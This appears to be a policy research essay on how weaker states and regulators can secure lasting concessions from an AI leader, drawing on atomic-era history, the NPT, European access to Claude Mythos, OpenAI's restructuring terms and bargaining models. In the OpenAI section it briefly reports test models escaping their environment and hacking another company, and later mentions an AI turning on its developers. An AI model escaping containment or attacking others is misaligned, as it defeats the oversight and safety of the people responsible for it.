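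For AI, this means a larger concession isn't always safer. If a veto lets South Korea block American projects every month, Washington will have a strong motive to get rid of it. Washington would have less reason to regret a veto limited to a few grave matters, and such a veto might last longer.

The analogy is also weaker than it may appear, because British workers still had leverage after they got the vote. Employers and the army still needed them, and their unions were growing. The vote may have lasted partly because workers remained risky to antagonize. A country facing a decisive AI lead could not count on keeping such leverage, and would have to rely almost entirely on the concession itself.

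### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb is closer to a middle power's situation today. In 1943 Britain had valuable scientists and research but could not easily build the plants a bomb required during the war, while the United States could. Britain had leverage because the United States would succeed sooner with British help.

At Quebec in August 1943, Churchill obtained terms that any middle power would want. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) committed Britain and the United States never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. It also set up a joint committee in Washington to agree on the programme and allocate scarce materials. In return, Churchill gave up any commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. At Hyde Park in September 1944, he and Roosevelt added that full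 collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan until both countries agreed to end it.

The consent right took effect at once, and Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan in 1945. However, the agreement was secret and few members of Congress knew of it, so it had no defenders there and nobody would notice if it lapsed.

It began to fail within months of the Japanese surrender. In November 1945, President Truman, British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help with a plutonium reactor, Truman replied that he had understood those words to cover only basic science. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, records Attlee's response that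 Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it catch up. A country that abandoned its own AI programme in exchange for access might make the same complaint. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act, then put tight legal limits on what American officials could share.

Britain still had uranium. Under an interim arrangement in July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain accumulated far more than it could use while the American bomb programme ran short. This arrangement did much better on the four tests than the written promises, because the ore was in Britain, where the British could count it and the Americans couldn't recover it by reinterpreting the agreement.

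In late 1947, the United States reopened negotiations, mainly to get the uranium but also to end the consent right, which had greatly disturbed leading senators once they learned of it. Lovett (1948) described the talks to the congressional committee on atomic energy in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*. The British arrived under instructions not to ship any of their stockpile of about 3,200 tons. The Americans replied that nobody in the West could feel safe if American bomb production suffered. The British delegation went home to consult and came back ready to give way.

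The agreement of January 1948 gave the United States the entire output of the Belgian Congo for two years and cut the British stockpile to a small fraction of its size. It cancelled almost all earlier atomic agreements. The US State Department (1952) later noted that none of the exceptions concerned the use of the bomb. Britain was freed from the clause on commercial uses and got an exchange of information in agreed areas, as far as American law allowed. Lovett told the committee that the United States stood "to learn more than we give".

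In December 1950, with American troops in retreat in Korea, Attlee went to Washington to try to recover part of the right of consent that Britain had held seven years earlier. Truman said he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put that in writing. Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it. Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950) documents the exchange. Truman's officials then argued that he had corrected himself and that the promise should be removed from the record. The British kept it in their own files but deleted it from the copy of the minutes they gave the Americans. This left Britain with an oral promise that the American side denied having made.

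Holding on to its uranium would have given Britain less leverage than the size of the stockpile suggests. Britain relied on the American bomb for its own protection, so slowing American production by withholding uranium would have hurt Britain too. Full cooperation returned in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bombs. Alarm at Soviet progress contributed, but Britain's ability to manage without American help probably did more to restore cooperation than any of the signed agreements.

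### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain between five states that had the bomb and many that agreed not to acquire it. Several states in the second group, such as Sweden and West Germany, could probably have built one, which gave them bargaining power. Some of them asked for definite steps towards disarmament in return. Instead, they got Article VI, which commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

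By the four tests, the disarmament promise in Article VI is a declaration, because it has no deadline, quantities or inspectors. States without nuclear weapons accepted international inspection of their own nuclear facilities, but the five nuclear-weapon states did not have to prove progress on disarmament to anyone.

The treaty's duration was a better concession. Several industrial states had refused to bind themselves forever, so the treaty ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This limit took effect with the treaty, its date was known in advance, and the five nuclear powers could not remove it by themselves. The other states would also regain their leverage in 1995, however powerful the five had become by then.

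In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons used their leverage over the renewal of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in doing so gave it up. Indonesia and others favoured fixed periods, with a fresh decision at the end of each, but the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. In return, the nuclear powers accepted principles that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and early negotiations on a ban on making material for bombs. They also accepted stronger five-yearly reviews and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but the American Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. There is still no treaty on bomb material and no weapons-free zone in the Middle East.

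The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, mostly because of the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of those agreements expired in February 2026. Members can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, but threatening to do so gives most of them little leverage, because they would lose the assurance that their neighbours aren't building bombs.

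For the same reason, it is uncertain how much the non-nuclear states gave away in 1995. Most of them wanted the treaty to continue for their own safety, so they might never have dared to let it lapse. Extending it for fixed periods would at least have let them ask periodically what the nuclear powers had done. A middle power negotiating over AI could take this as a reason to prefer agreements that expire and to be careful about what it accepts in exchange for making them permanent.

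### Europe's access to Claude Mythos 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in all major operating systems and web browsers. It withheld the model from the public and let selected organisations use it to repair their own software. The twelve named partners were mainly American technology companies and banks (Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026). More than forty other organisations and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access.

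The European Union asked to be included, and its bargaining power came mainly from being a customer. Chatham House thinks that countries negotiating as a bloc can appeal to two interests they share with AI companies: keeping clients' trust and preventing large-scale disruption. Leicht, writing in *Cut Off* before the events of June, was sceptical of buyers' power because each additional user of a frontier model takes up scarce chips. A developer already short of compute therefore has less reason to court a new market than a company selling ordinary software.

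After talks, Anthropic opened the programme on 2 June to European bodies, including ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. NATO also got access. Ten days later, the US ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to its top models, which Anthropic called disproportionate but did (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

The access was a real benefit. ENISA could use the model immediately and would know at once if it stopped working. But Europe had no agreed way to respond to losing access.

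ENISA lost its access in the shutdown, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs to the preview version, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). Because Anthropic had switched off Mythos 5 for Americans as well, some American companies shared the European users' interest in restoring access for a time. About two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic supply certain "trusted" American firms again, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). That must have reduced the domestic pressure to help the Europeans, who waited until 1 July.

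Europe therefore has its access back on much the same terms as before. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that a private company grants this access, and a foreign government licenses it and can revoke it at will. They consider the official reason for the order overstated. They also point out that access, even when it works, gives Europe no say in how developers train and test a model. They would prefer mid-sized economies to build models together.

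Allies could try to make a licence harder to revoke. Leicht proposes that they offer American companies cheap or guaranteed electricity for data centres on their soil, in exchange for a contractual right to frontier models. If a company broke the contract, the host could cut the power and leave an expensive data centre idle. If Washington ordered the breach, it would anger American investors. This would bring the licence closer to a structural concession, because the host could retaliate on its own. The host's leverage would decline as the leader built more capacity elsewhere, so a country that made this deal would want to keep its share of the leader's total capacity from shrinking.

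### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The weaker party can also be a regulator. OpenAI began as a charity, and the charity's board controlled the business it later created. In December 2024, the company announced a plan that would have ended that control. Because OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, the attorneys general of those states were responsible for protecting its charitable assets, and either could have gone to court to stop the plan. OpenAI was also under time pressure, since part of a large investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on it completing a restructuring by the end of 2025.

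Many critics wanted the officials to block the change or insist on full charitable control. OpenAI conceded in May 2025 that the charity would stay in charge, and in October the two states allowed a modified restructuring. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and the sole right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A foundation safety committee can require the company to reduce risks and can halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' interests. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before it significantly changes its governance.

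These are rights over who decides, they took effect with the restructuring, and the duty to give notice makes a quiet reversal difficult. The states can still sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments, and they don't need its cooperation to do so. But they used their strongest leverage when they let the restructuring proceed. Unwinding a company in which investors have since put billions of dollars would be far harder than preventing its creation would have been.

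The company's internal checks are less independent than they look. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except the chair of the safety committee also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. The terms gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the terms have worked since. If the safety committee privately persuades managers to postpone a model, the public can't tell that it objected. The power to halt releases also does little about what happens before a release. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with their safeguards off broke out of their test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. This could have happened without OpenAI breaking any of the terms. If the most dangerous moments come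 during training and testing, a future regulator should ask for the right to stop those too.

### How far four cases can go

These cases are a biased sample. They are famous or recent, and two are well known because the weaker party was disappointed. Concessions that have worked quietly for decades attract less attention. The satellite organisation Intelsat, in which the United States gradually gave up its dominant share, is a more encouraging precedent for shared control. Weak clauses are also easier to spot in hindsight. A fairer study would take every concession of a certain kind, have people score each one on the four tests without knowing the outcome, and compare how long the strong and weak ones lasted. Treisman at least examined all the democratisations he could identify, and his results were much less tidy than the theory.

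Each case also has rival explanations. Britain may have lost its consent right because Roosevelt died and nobody had told Congress, rather than because the agreement was badly designed. Washington may have restored Europe's access simply because its security concern had gone away. The stronger party also did not have a decisive advantage in any of the four cases. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it still needed Congolese ore and British goodwill.

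The cases still show that neither a leader's signature nor current access guarantees that a concession will last. Britain's right of consent did not survive even though a head of government had signed it, and access that worked on 2 June no longer worked on 12 June. Britain in 1948 and the non-nuclear states in 1995 each gave up something that would have let them bargain again later, largely in exchange for promises. These two examples suggest that before signing, a weaker party should work out what leverage it will still have afterwards. Two examples are weak support for a rule, but this one takes little effort to follow.

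## Why a leader might agree

South Korea can ask for shared control of an American data centre, but Washington would have to put it in place. A government that expects to win the AI race has little obvious reason to share what it wins. It might do so anyway if it isn't certain of winning, or if its rivals can make the rest of the race costly and dangerous.

### Insurance against losing

Before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first, every contender has a reason to want the winner to share. Philosophers say that people who choose rules without knowing who will benefit from them are behind a veil of ignorance. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this idea to the United States and China, arguing that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources "is valued more than a 20% chance of controlling 100%". A country with an 80% chance of winning should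 likewise prefer a guaranteed 80% to a one-in-five risk of ending up with nothing, but it loses this reason to share once it has won.

In a model by Forethought, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today, and both know that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both have logarithmic utility, which means they value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 to 100 units is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

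On this scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and a single unit has a value of 0. If the American chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth 4p to the United States, the same as holding 10⁴ᵖ units for certain. At even odds, the gamble pays about 5,000 units on average but is worth only 100 certain units to either country. An even split would guarantee each country 5,000, fifty times as much. The United States should accept an even split if its chance of winning is below about 0.92, and China should do so if the American chance is above about 0.08.

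So a leader with a 90% chance of winning should still prefer an equal share to a race. But it could hold out for more, because the laggard (this literature's term for the side that is behind) would settle for very little. The United States will refuse anything below 10⁴ᵖ units, which leaves China with at most 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ. The table gives these limits for several cases. They extend Forethought's model and are not in its article. The last column assumes a milder dislike of risk, in which each side values resources by their square root.

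| American chance of winning | Most China could obtain, logarithmic utility | Most China could obtain, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,900 | 7,450 |
| 0.8 | 8,415 | 3,568 |
| 0.9 | 6,019 | 1,882 |
| 0.99 | 880 | 197 |
| 0.999 | 92 | 20 |

Most of the fall in China's ceiling comes late. With logarithmic utility, the ceiling is still above half of everything when the American chance reaches 0.9, but it is below a tenth by 0.99. Even 92 units, about 1% of the total, is nine times what China has today in this model, but the United States would control the other 99%.

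A leader tempted to wait might still agree now if its rival offers more than waiting is worth. Suppose the American chance is 0.9 today, and next year's results will move it to either 0.99 or 0.81 with equal probability. Suppose too that, whenever the two countries make a deal, each gets the minimum it would accept and they split the rest evenly. A deal today on those terms would give the United States about 6,990 units and China about 3,010, while waiting is worth about 7,490 to the United States and only about 1,350 to China. China could therefore offer the United States 8,000 units now and keep 2,000, and both would do better than by waiting.

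Forethought argues that this holds generally. On average, delay shrinks the total gain from a deal, so the laggard can compensate the leader for signing early and still be better off than if it waited. A weaker party that wants an early agreement should probably expect to take less than an even share of the gains in return.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that both governments agree on the odds, but a deal can survive some disagreement. If each country believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each demands 3,981 units, and the 10,000 available are enough for both. If each believes it has a 95% chance, together they demand about 12,600, which is more than the total, so no deal is possible. With square-root utility, a deal becomes impossible once each is more than about 70% confident, and two proud governments could easily be that confident.

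Logarithmic utility is a strong assumption for a government bargaining over power. A leader that valued each additional unit of power equally would gain nothing from the insurance, and one that valued primacy for its own sake might prefer the gamble. Companies may also be less cautious than governments, because their investors can protect themselves by owning shares in several AI developers and don't need any one of them to share its gains.

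A leader is also more likely to make concessions if it expects to fare badly should its rival win. If the winner's AI made everyone richer and the loser could expect 1,000 units, the United States would have much less to fear from losing. With a 90% chance of winning and logarithmic utility, it would accept no less than 7,943 units, so the most China could obtain would fall from 6,019 units to 2,057.

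A leader has little reason to insure itself by sharing with countries that cannot win. The Netherlands has almost no chance of building superintelligence first, so the United States gains no protection by promising it a share. But the Netherlands can affect which of the two contenders wins. Suppose losing the machines made by the Dutch company ASML would cut the American chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.8. With logarithmic utility, the United States would give up as much as 6,400 of the 10,000 units it hoped to win in order to keep getting the machines. If it valued every unit equally, it would give up about 1,100. Either would be a lot to give up for one supplier's cooperation, but the United States could easily break a promise to share future winnings.

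The weakest point of the insurance argument is that it explains why a leader would sign an agreement but not why the leader would honor it later. On Forethought's figures, a country that holds half of everything under an agreement gains by breaking it once it is more than about 92% sure of winning the struggle that follows. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that the most stable agreement is the one that adds least to the first defector's chance of winning. An agreement is also more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, since a country that restarts the race would lose that protection.

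Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small breaches before they add up to a large one. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and no single breach would be decisive. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences for a similar reason, since a country that remains vulnerable has less to gain from cheating.

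Another option is an agreement that covers only the next twenty years or so. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its members didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But if one side is much stronger when the agreement expires, the new terms will reflect that, and both sides may start racing as the date approaches. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's expiry date gave non-nuclear states leverage in 1995, but an expiry date would do little for a country that had nothing left to bargain with by then.

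Forethought is somewhat optimistic that a mix of such methods could enforce a deal, but acknowledges that they would be untested.

### A laggard that can still catch up

A leader might also share because the laggard will otherwise keep racing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, model two states that build up a stock of AI knowledge, one of which starts ahead. Each round goes as follows:

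1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds a unit to its knowledge. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. If a discovery pushes the frontier forward, it may turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance which discovery this will be.
4. The state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to give to the other.

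The states split the benefit of any knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps all the benefit of knowledge only it has. In every round after the breakthrough, the winner gains a fixed amount and the loser loses a fixed amount.

The states can avoid a race with a simple bargain. The laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one unit of older knowledge each time it makes a discovery, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader withholds a unit or the laggard does any research, sharing ends for good and both return to what they would have done without an agreement, usually racing. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Under the bargain, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gains knowledge without doing research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

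Suppose the leader paid the laggard in money instead. The laggard would learn nothing from the payments, so the gap would grow as the leader continued its research. Eventually the laggard might be so far behind that racing would no longer be worthwhile, and the leader could safely stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and resume its research just before that point. The leader would foresee that in turn and stop paying a little earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the agreement would never begin. A single large payment in advance would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

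Sharing knowledge avoids this because the laggard stays close enough to be a threat. Sharing has the greatest advantage over payments when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably still far away. Payments can work when discoveries are slow, and in some cases they work where sharing does not.

Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could also compensate the laggard by letting it use the leader's technology without learning how it works. Most access to American AI models works this way. Such access probably has the same weakness as money, because a country that rents a model gets the benefits but may come no closer to building one. Access to Mythos 5 helped Europe repair software but didn't make it more of a competitor to Anthropic.

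In one of the draft's numerical examples, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40% of rounds. Each frontier discovery has a one in ten chance of being the breakthrough, which gives the winner a payoff of 1 a round and the loser a payoff of −4. Both states keep to the bargain if the laggard is 2 units behind. If the laggard is only 1 unit behind, it defects because it has a good chance of winning. If it is 3 or more units behind, the leader defects because it has little to fear from a race.

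If the penalty for losing is only 1 a round, the bargain fails whatever the size of the lead. The laggard would be willing to stop research however close behind it was, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. So higher stakes can make a deal easier, as long as the leader still thinks it could lose.

A deal doesn't always require a middle-sized gap. When ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a distant laggard gives up, and the leader has no reason to offer it anything. When they bring very large benefits, there may be no gap at which a deal works. Nobody has measured real countries in these units, so we can't tell from the example whether China is at 2 or at 3. Most middle powers, though, are clearly too far behind for such a bargain.

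The bargain can hold despite some secrecy. If the laggard can do hidden research, it may still prefer not to when the breakthrough is many rounds away or accidents are likely and damaging. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree that it will hand over one unit of research every few rounds. But an unlucky leader may have nothing to hand over when a unit is due, and the deal can then collapse because the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating. Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice the leader might release all its research up to a certain date.

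In return, the laggard concedes the race. In the example, the leader is certain to win, and the laggard loses 4 in every round from then on. Stafford and Trager allow no moves after the breakthrough, so they don't address whether the winner would honour its promises. Shared knowledge does well on three of the tests for a structural concession, because the laggard gets it now and can check that it is useful, and the leader can't take it back. But after the breakthrough the laggard can no longer respond to a breach, so a country that agreed to such a bargain would need some other protection afterwards.

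### When a disaster would hit both sides

A leader that fears its own technology has another reason to make a deal. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when competing firms would slow down without government intervention.

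Each of two firms chooses how fast to develop AI, from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady but slower rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk increases as the firm gets further ahead.

Suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 20% a year, and safety research advances at half the firms' full speed. By the paper's formula, both firms are better off keeping pace with safety research if racing would bring an average disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. They may still race, however. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels either can be stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

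In this arrangement, the firm that is behind races until it draws level, while the leader goes as far beyond the safe level as suits it and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. A leader that paces may therefore lose its lead, which is a larger concession than the word "pacing" suggests. Many of today's frontier developers might balk at this in practice, even if they accepted it in theory.

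Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. A leader that wants its rivals to slow down therefore has a selfish reason to let them see what it is doing, provided they do the same. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

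*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, rivals can rush to deploy general AI even when each expects to lose by doing so, because being beaten would be worse. A voluntary pause does not change those incentives, so the paper predicts it will fail. On that view, a leader's sincere fear of disaster isn't enough for an agreement, and the terms have to change what each side gains by breaking it.

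### Why a leader might refuse

A leader's simplest reason to refuse is that it expects to win, and American strategy treats winning as important. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, quotes the claim in the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power". A government that believes this and puts its chances of winning at 99% will offer its rivals little, even if it dislikes risk. A less confident government may still expect to bargain from a stronger position next year.

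A leader may also fear leaks. If it gives an ally its research or a copy of its model weights, spies have one more place to steal them from. In Gan's scenario, a rival at first owes most of its progress to copying, so one leak could undo much of a lead. Inspectors might carry secrets home too. The nuclear precedent gives this worry some support. Help with nuclear energy persuaded some states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Stafford and Trager cite research suggesting that states which received such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them.

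Some concessions carry less risk of leaks than others. An ally can hold a key to a data centre without learning how the models inside it work, so a leader that worries about espionage might grant this kind of veto more readily than it would share knowledge. The weaker party could use the key to interrupt the leader's work but, unlike shared knowledge, the key wouldn't help it keep up.

A leader might also refuse because the other side may not comply. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If both consider a catastrophe terrible enough, both pause out of self-interest. But in some cases, which the paper calls "Subversion", the leader has a good chance of winning but fears catastrophe enough to pause, while the laggard sees an opportunity to overtake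 it and keeps racing. A leader that suspects it is in this situation would be right to refuse a pause it couldn't verify, even if it wanted one.

Roussel and colleagues also find that the pressure to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level, which is when Forethought finds that a deal is most valuable. These results are compatible because at even odds both sides have the most to gain from an agreement, but either could win by breaking it. The best time to sign an agreement may therefore also be when it most needs strong enforcement.

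A leader may think that the world would be safer if it dominated. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Amodei's call that year for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". It also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected superintelligence to give its owners complete dominance. If an authoritarian state would otherwise win, an American president might see any shared control as a risk to liberal democracy.

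A secure lead could also make it easier to be careful, since a country far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument, but they think other countries might agree to let the leader keep its lead if it could credibly promise to share power and benefits later. The leader would then get a safety margin in exchange for giving the others a share of control. They admit that making the promise credible is difficult.

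Katzke and Futerman reply that the argument for dominance is self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one country overpower every other, that country's rivals have a strong reason to attack before the superintelligence is finished. An AI that could defeat the Chinese army could presumably also threaten the country that built it, if its developers lost control. And a government that controlled such a system could ignore its own courts and voters, weakening the democracy the system was meant to defend.

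They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what is at stake, the leader might keep its project secret, or the rival might believe it can still win. The scale of the project makes secrecy unlikely, and a rival that could still win gives the leader a reason to insure against losing. A confident leader therefore risks losing if the race is close and provoking an attack if it is far ahead.

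The argument applies only if rivals expect the leader to gain a decisive advantage and can do something about it. It is therefore much more relevant to how the United States should treat China than to how it should treat South Korea.

### Whether restraint would serve the leader

Patell and Guest consider the objection that the United States should make no concessions to its adversaries. They answer that restraint would benefit Americans. A preventive war against China would be extremely costly even if the United States won, and a credible US assurance not to threaten China's survival could make such a war less likely. Accepting this argument only requires judging that the ability to crush an adversary isn't worth the added risk of war. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep the balance stable rather than to maximise its chance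 of winning.

The strength of this answer depends on the leader's aims. In the earlier example, a conflict costs the leader 50, and only an aggressive leader gains 200 by exploiting its advantage. If a binding limit on the leader's conduct would remove the danger of war, a restrained leader should accept it however small the danger, because it gives up nothing it wants. An aggressive leader should accept the limit only if it thinks war is otherwise more than 80% likely. If the war might turn nuclear and cost 1,000, the threshold drops to about 17%.

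The argument should persuade a cautious government, but it may fail with the governments that other countries most need to restrain. A future president might be more aggressive than the current one, so other countries have a reason to seek the limit while a cautious government is in office.

Opinions differ on how likely the war is. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the factors that would raise or lower the danger, and Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of the range of opinion. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, predicts that the military advantages of moving first will be smaller than they appear, because armies adapt and decisive victories over major powers are hard to achieve. If governments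 come to share this view, rivals will have less reason to attack, and the leader will have less reason to offer reassurance but also less reason to race.

The risk of war probably also depends on the size of the lead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, observes that China will probably remain a great power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. A wide gap would alarm Beijing far more. Fear of war could therefore give a leader more reason to make concessions as it pulls ahead, even though it would need insurance less. That reason would disappear once rivals could no longer attack effectively.

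If China doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one to destroy the Chinese state, modest assurances could be enough to keep it from attacking. They would need to last only until China caught up or the strategic situation otherwise changed. But some assurances could backfire. If the United States suddenly promised never to strike first with AI-designed weapons, China might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

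Restraint in this sense is also a narrow concession. Patell and Guest even worry that adversaries could use the same methods of commitment to press less reasonable demands. A promise not to destroy China gives China no say over how American companies train their models, and it gives South Korea and the Netherlands no recourse if Washington cuts off their access. Nobody expects South Korea or the Netherlands to start a war over AI, so they would have to give the leader some other reason to agree.

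## What weaker parties can threaten or withhold

The Netherlands and South Korea can't intimidate the United States, but they sell it products it would struggle to get elsewhere. A threat to stop selling works only if losing the supply would hurt the leader more than making the concession, and if the weaker party could bear the damage to itself. Few of the available threats meet both conditions well.

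### The first stage of the Forethought plan

The plan that Davidson published with Forethought has the fullest list of sources of leverage. It starts from the American need for help against China, since nobody knows which of the two will develop superintelligence first or which would win the industrial expansion that followed. Davidson therefore proposes that middle powers support the United States and insist on frontier AI in return, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces.

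To secure this, the plan would have middle powers host data centres, use AI heavily, buy large stakes in AI companies once these list on stock exchanges, and back American foreign policy. They should also build a relationship with China that would make a threat to switch sides believable. Kill switches on American data centres would come much later, once governments understand what superintelligence means. Meanwhile, middle powers should build factories, robots and batteries, which gain value as AI improves.

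Davidson thinks access alone might keep middle powers economically important indefinitely if AI companies capture only a small part of the value AI creates, and if most of the owners of factories, expertise and trusted brands, who would get the rest, are outside the United States. Suppose AI creates 100 units of value and its developers, all American, keep 20. If three-quarters of the rest goes abroad, foreigners get 60, but they would get only 15 if the developers kept 80. Producers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small share of the value, and competition between AI companies would hold prices down, though a single developer with a long lead could charge much more.

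### Lithography machines, chips and memory

The Dutch government has the best-known leverage, ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, but it would be awkward to use against the United States. The main buyers of the machines are chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, and TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. If the Dutch banned sales to American factories, they would delay American plans to make more chips at home, but Nvidia could keep buying from TSMC. To reduce Nvidia's supply, the Dutch would also have to stop selling to Taiwan or stop servicing the machines already there.

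Taiwan could act faster by withholding the chips themselves. It is also the party that can least risk doing so, because it relies on the United States to deter a Chinese invasion.

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, had about four-fifths of the market in 2025, and the American company Micron had most of the rest. Leading AI chips need this memory, so a South Korean embargo would hurt within months. It would also wreck one of South Korea's most important export industries and antagonise the United States, which keeps about 28,500 troops in the country to protect it.

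None of these refusals would switch off the computers the leader already has. Five American cloud companies control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). An embargo would slow the growth of that computing power. By the square-root rule in Gan's scenario, developers with a quarter less compute than planned would advance about 13% more slowly. They would also lose revenue from customers they couldn't serve. Washington might tolerate this if it were years ahead of China, but probably not if it were only months ahead.

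The United States could also retaliate through the same supply chain. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and Brookings notes that American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

Some of these countries would also have something to withhold from China if it became the leader. China produces the most raw silicon, but Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon it used, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026).

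### Data-centre sites, energy and capital

Leicht proposes "compute for access", in which a host exchanges data-centre sites and power for access to frontier models. This works only if the host can build quickly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that a host would need to offer about a gigawatt within one to two years to attract a leading developer.

Leicht would rather make these deals with companies than with Washington, which tends to bring other disputes into the talks. In December 2025, American negotiators introduced food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain. Companies aren't wholly dependable either. OpenAI then backed away from its part of the deal, a British data centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. But a company that has invested heavily abroad has its own reasons to lobby against any order that would cut off the countries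 hosting it.

This lobbying would probably help more with ordinary commercial models than with the most dangerous ones. Reed, the interviewer, mentioned a Wired report that the June shutdown was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials linked to China. A data centre would have done little to settle that worry. Leicht answers that companies and agencies wanting such models would also have to meet American security standards, including on ties to China. A middle power that agreed would be giving up part of its outside option in exchange for access.

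If a country refuses to host a data center, the leader loses only that site's advantage over the next best one. Norway, the Gulf states and the United States itself all have sites to offer. The United Arab Emirates struggled even to get permission to import AI chips, so it couldn't ask for much more.

A host can at least make itself harder to punish. Leicht identifies three dangers for a country that imports AI: the supplier may raise prices, ration its service when chips are short, or cut the country off. Being able to switch suppliers protects against high prices, and spreading computing capacity across several places protects against rationing. Leicht recommends preparing for a complete cut-off with secure domestic data centres for national security work and a weaker allied model, such as one from the French company Mistral, as a fallback.

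Large investors have less leverage than their wealth suggests. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2 trillion, could buy a large stake in any listed AI company, but so could many other investors, and the company would lose little by refusing special terms to any one of them. Investors have more leverage when a developer urgently needs money, as OpenAI did when part of SoftBank's investment depended on OpenAI's restructuring.

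### Markets and regulation

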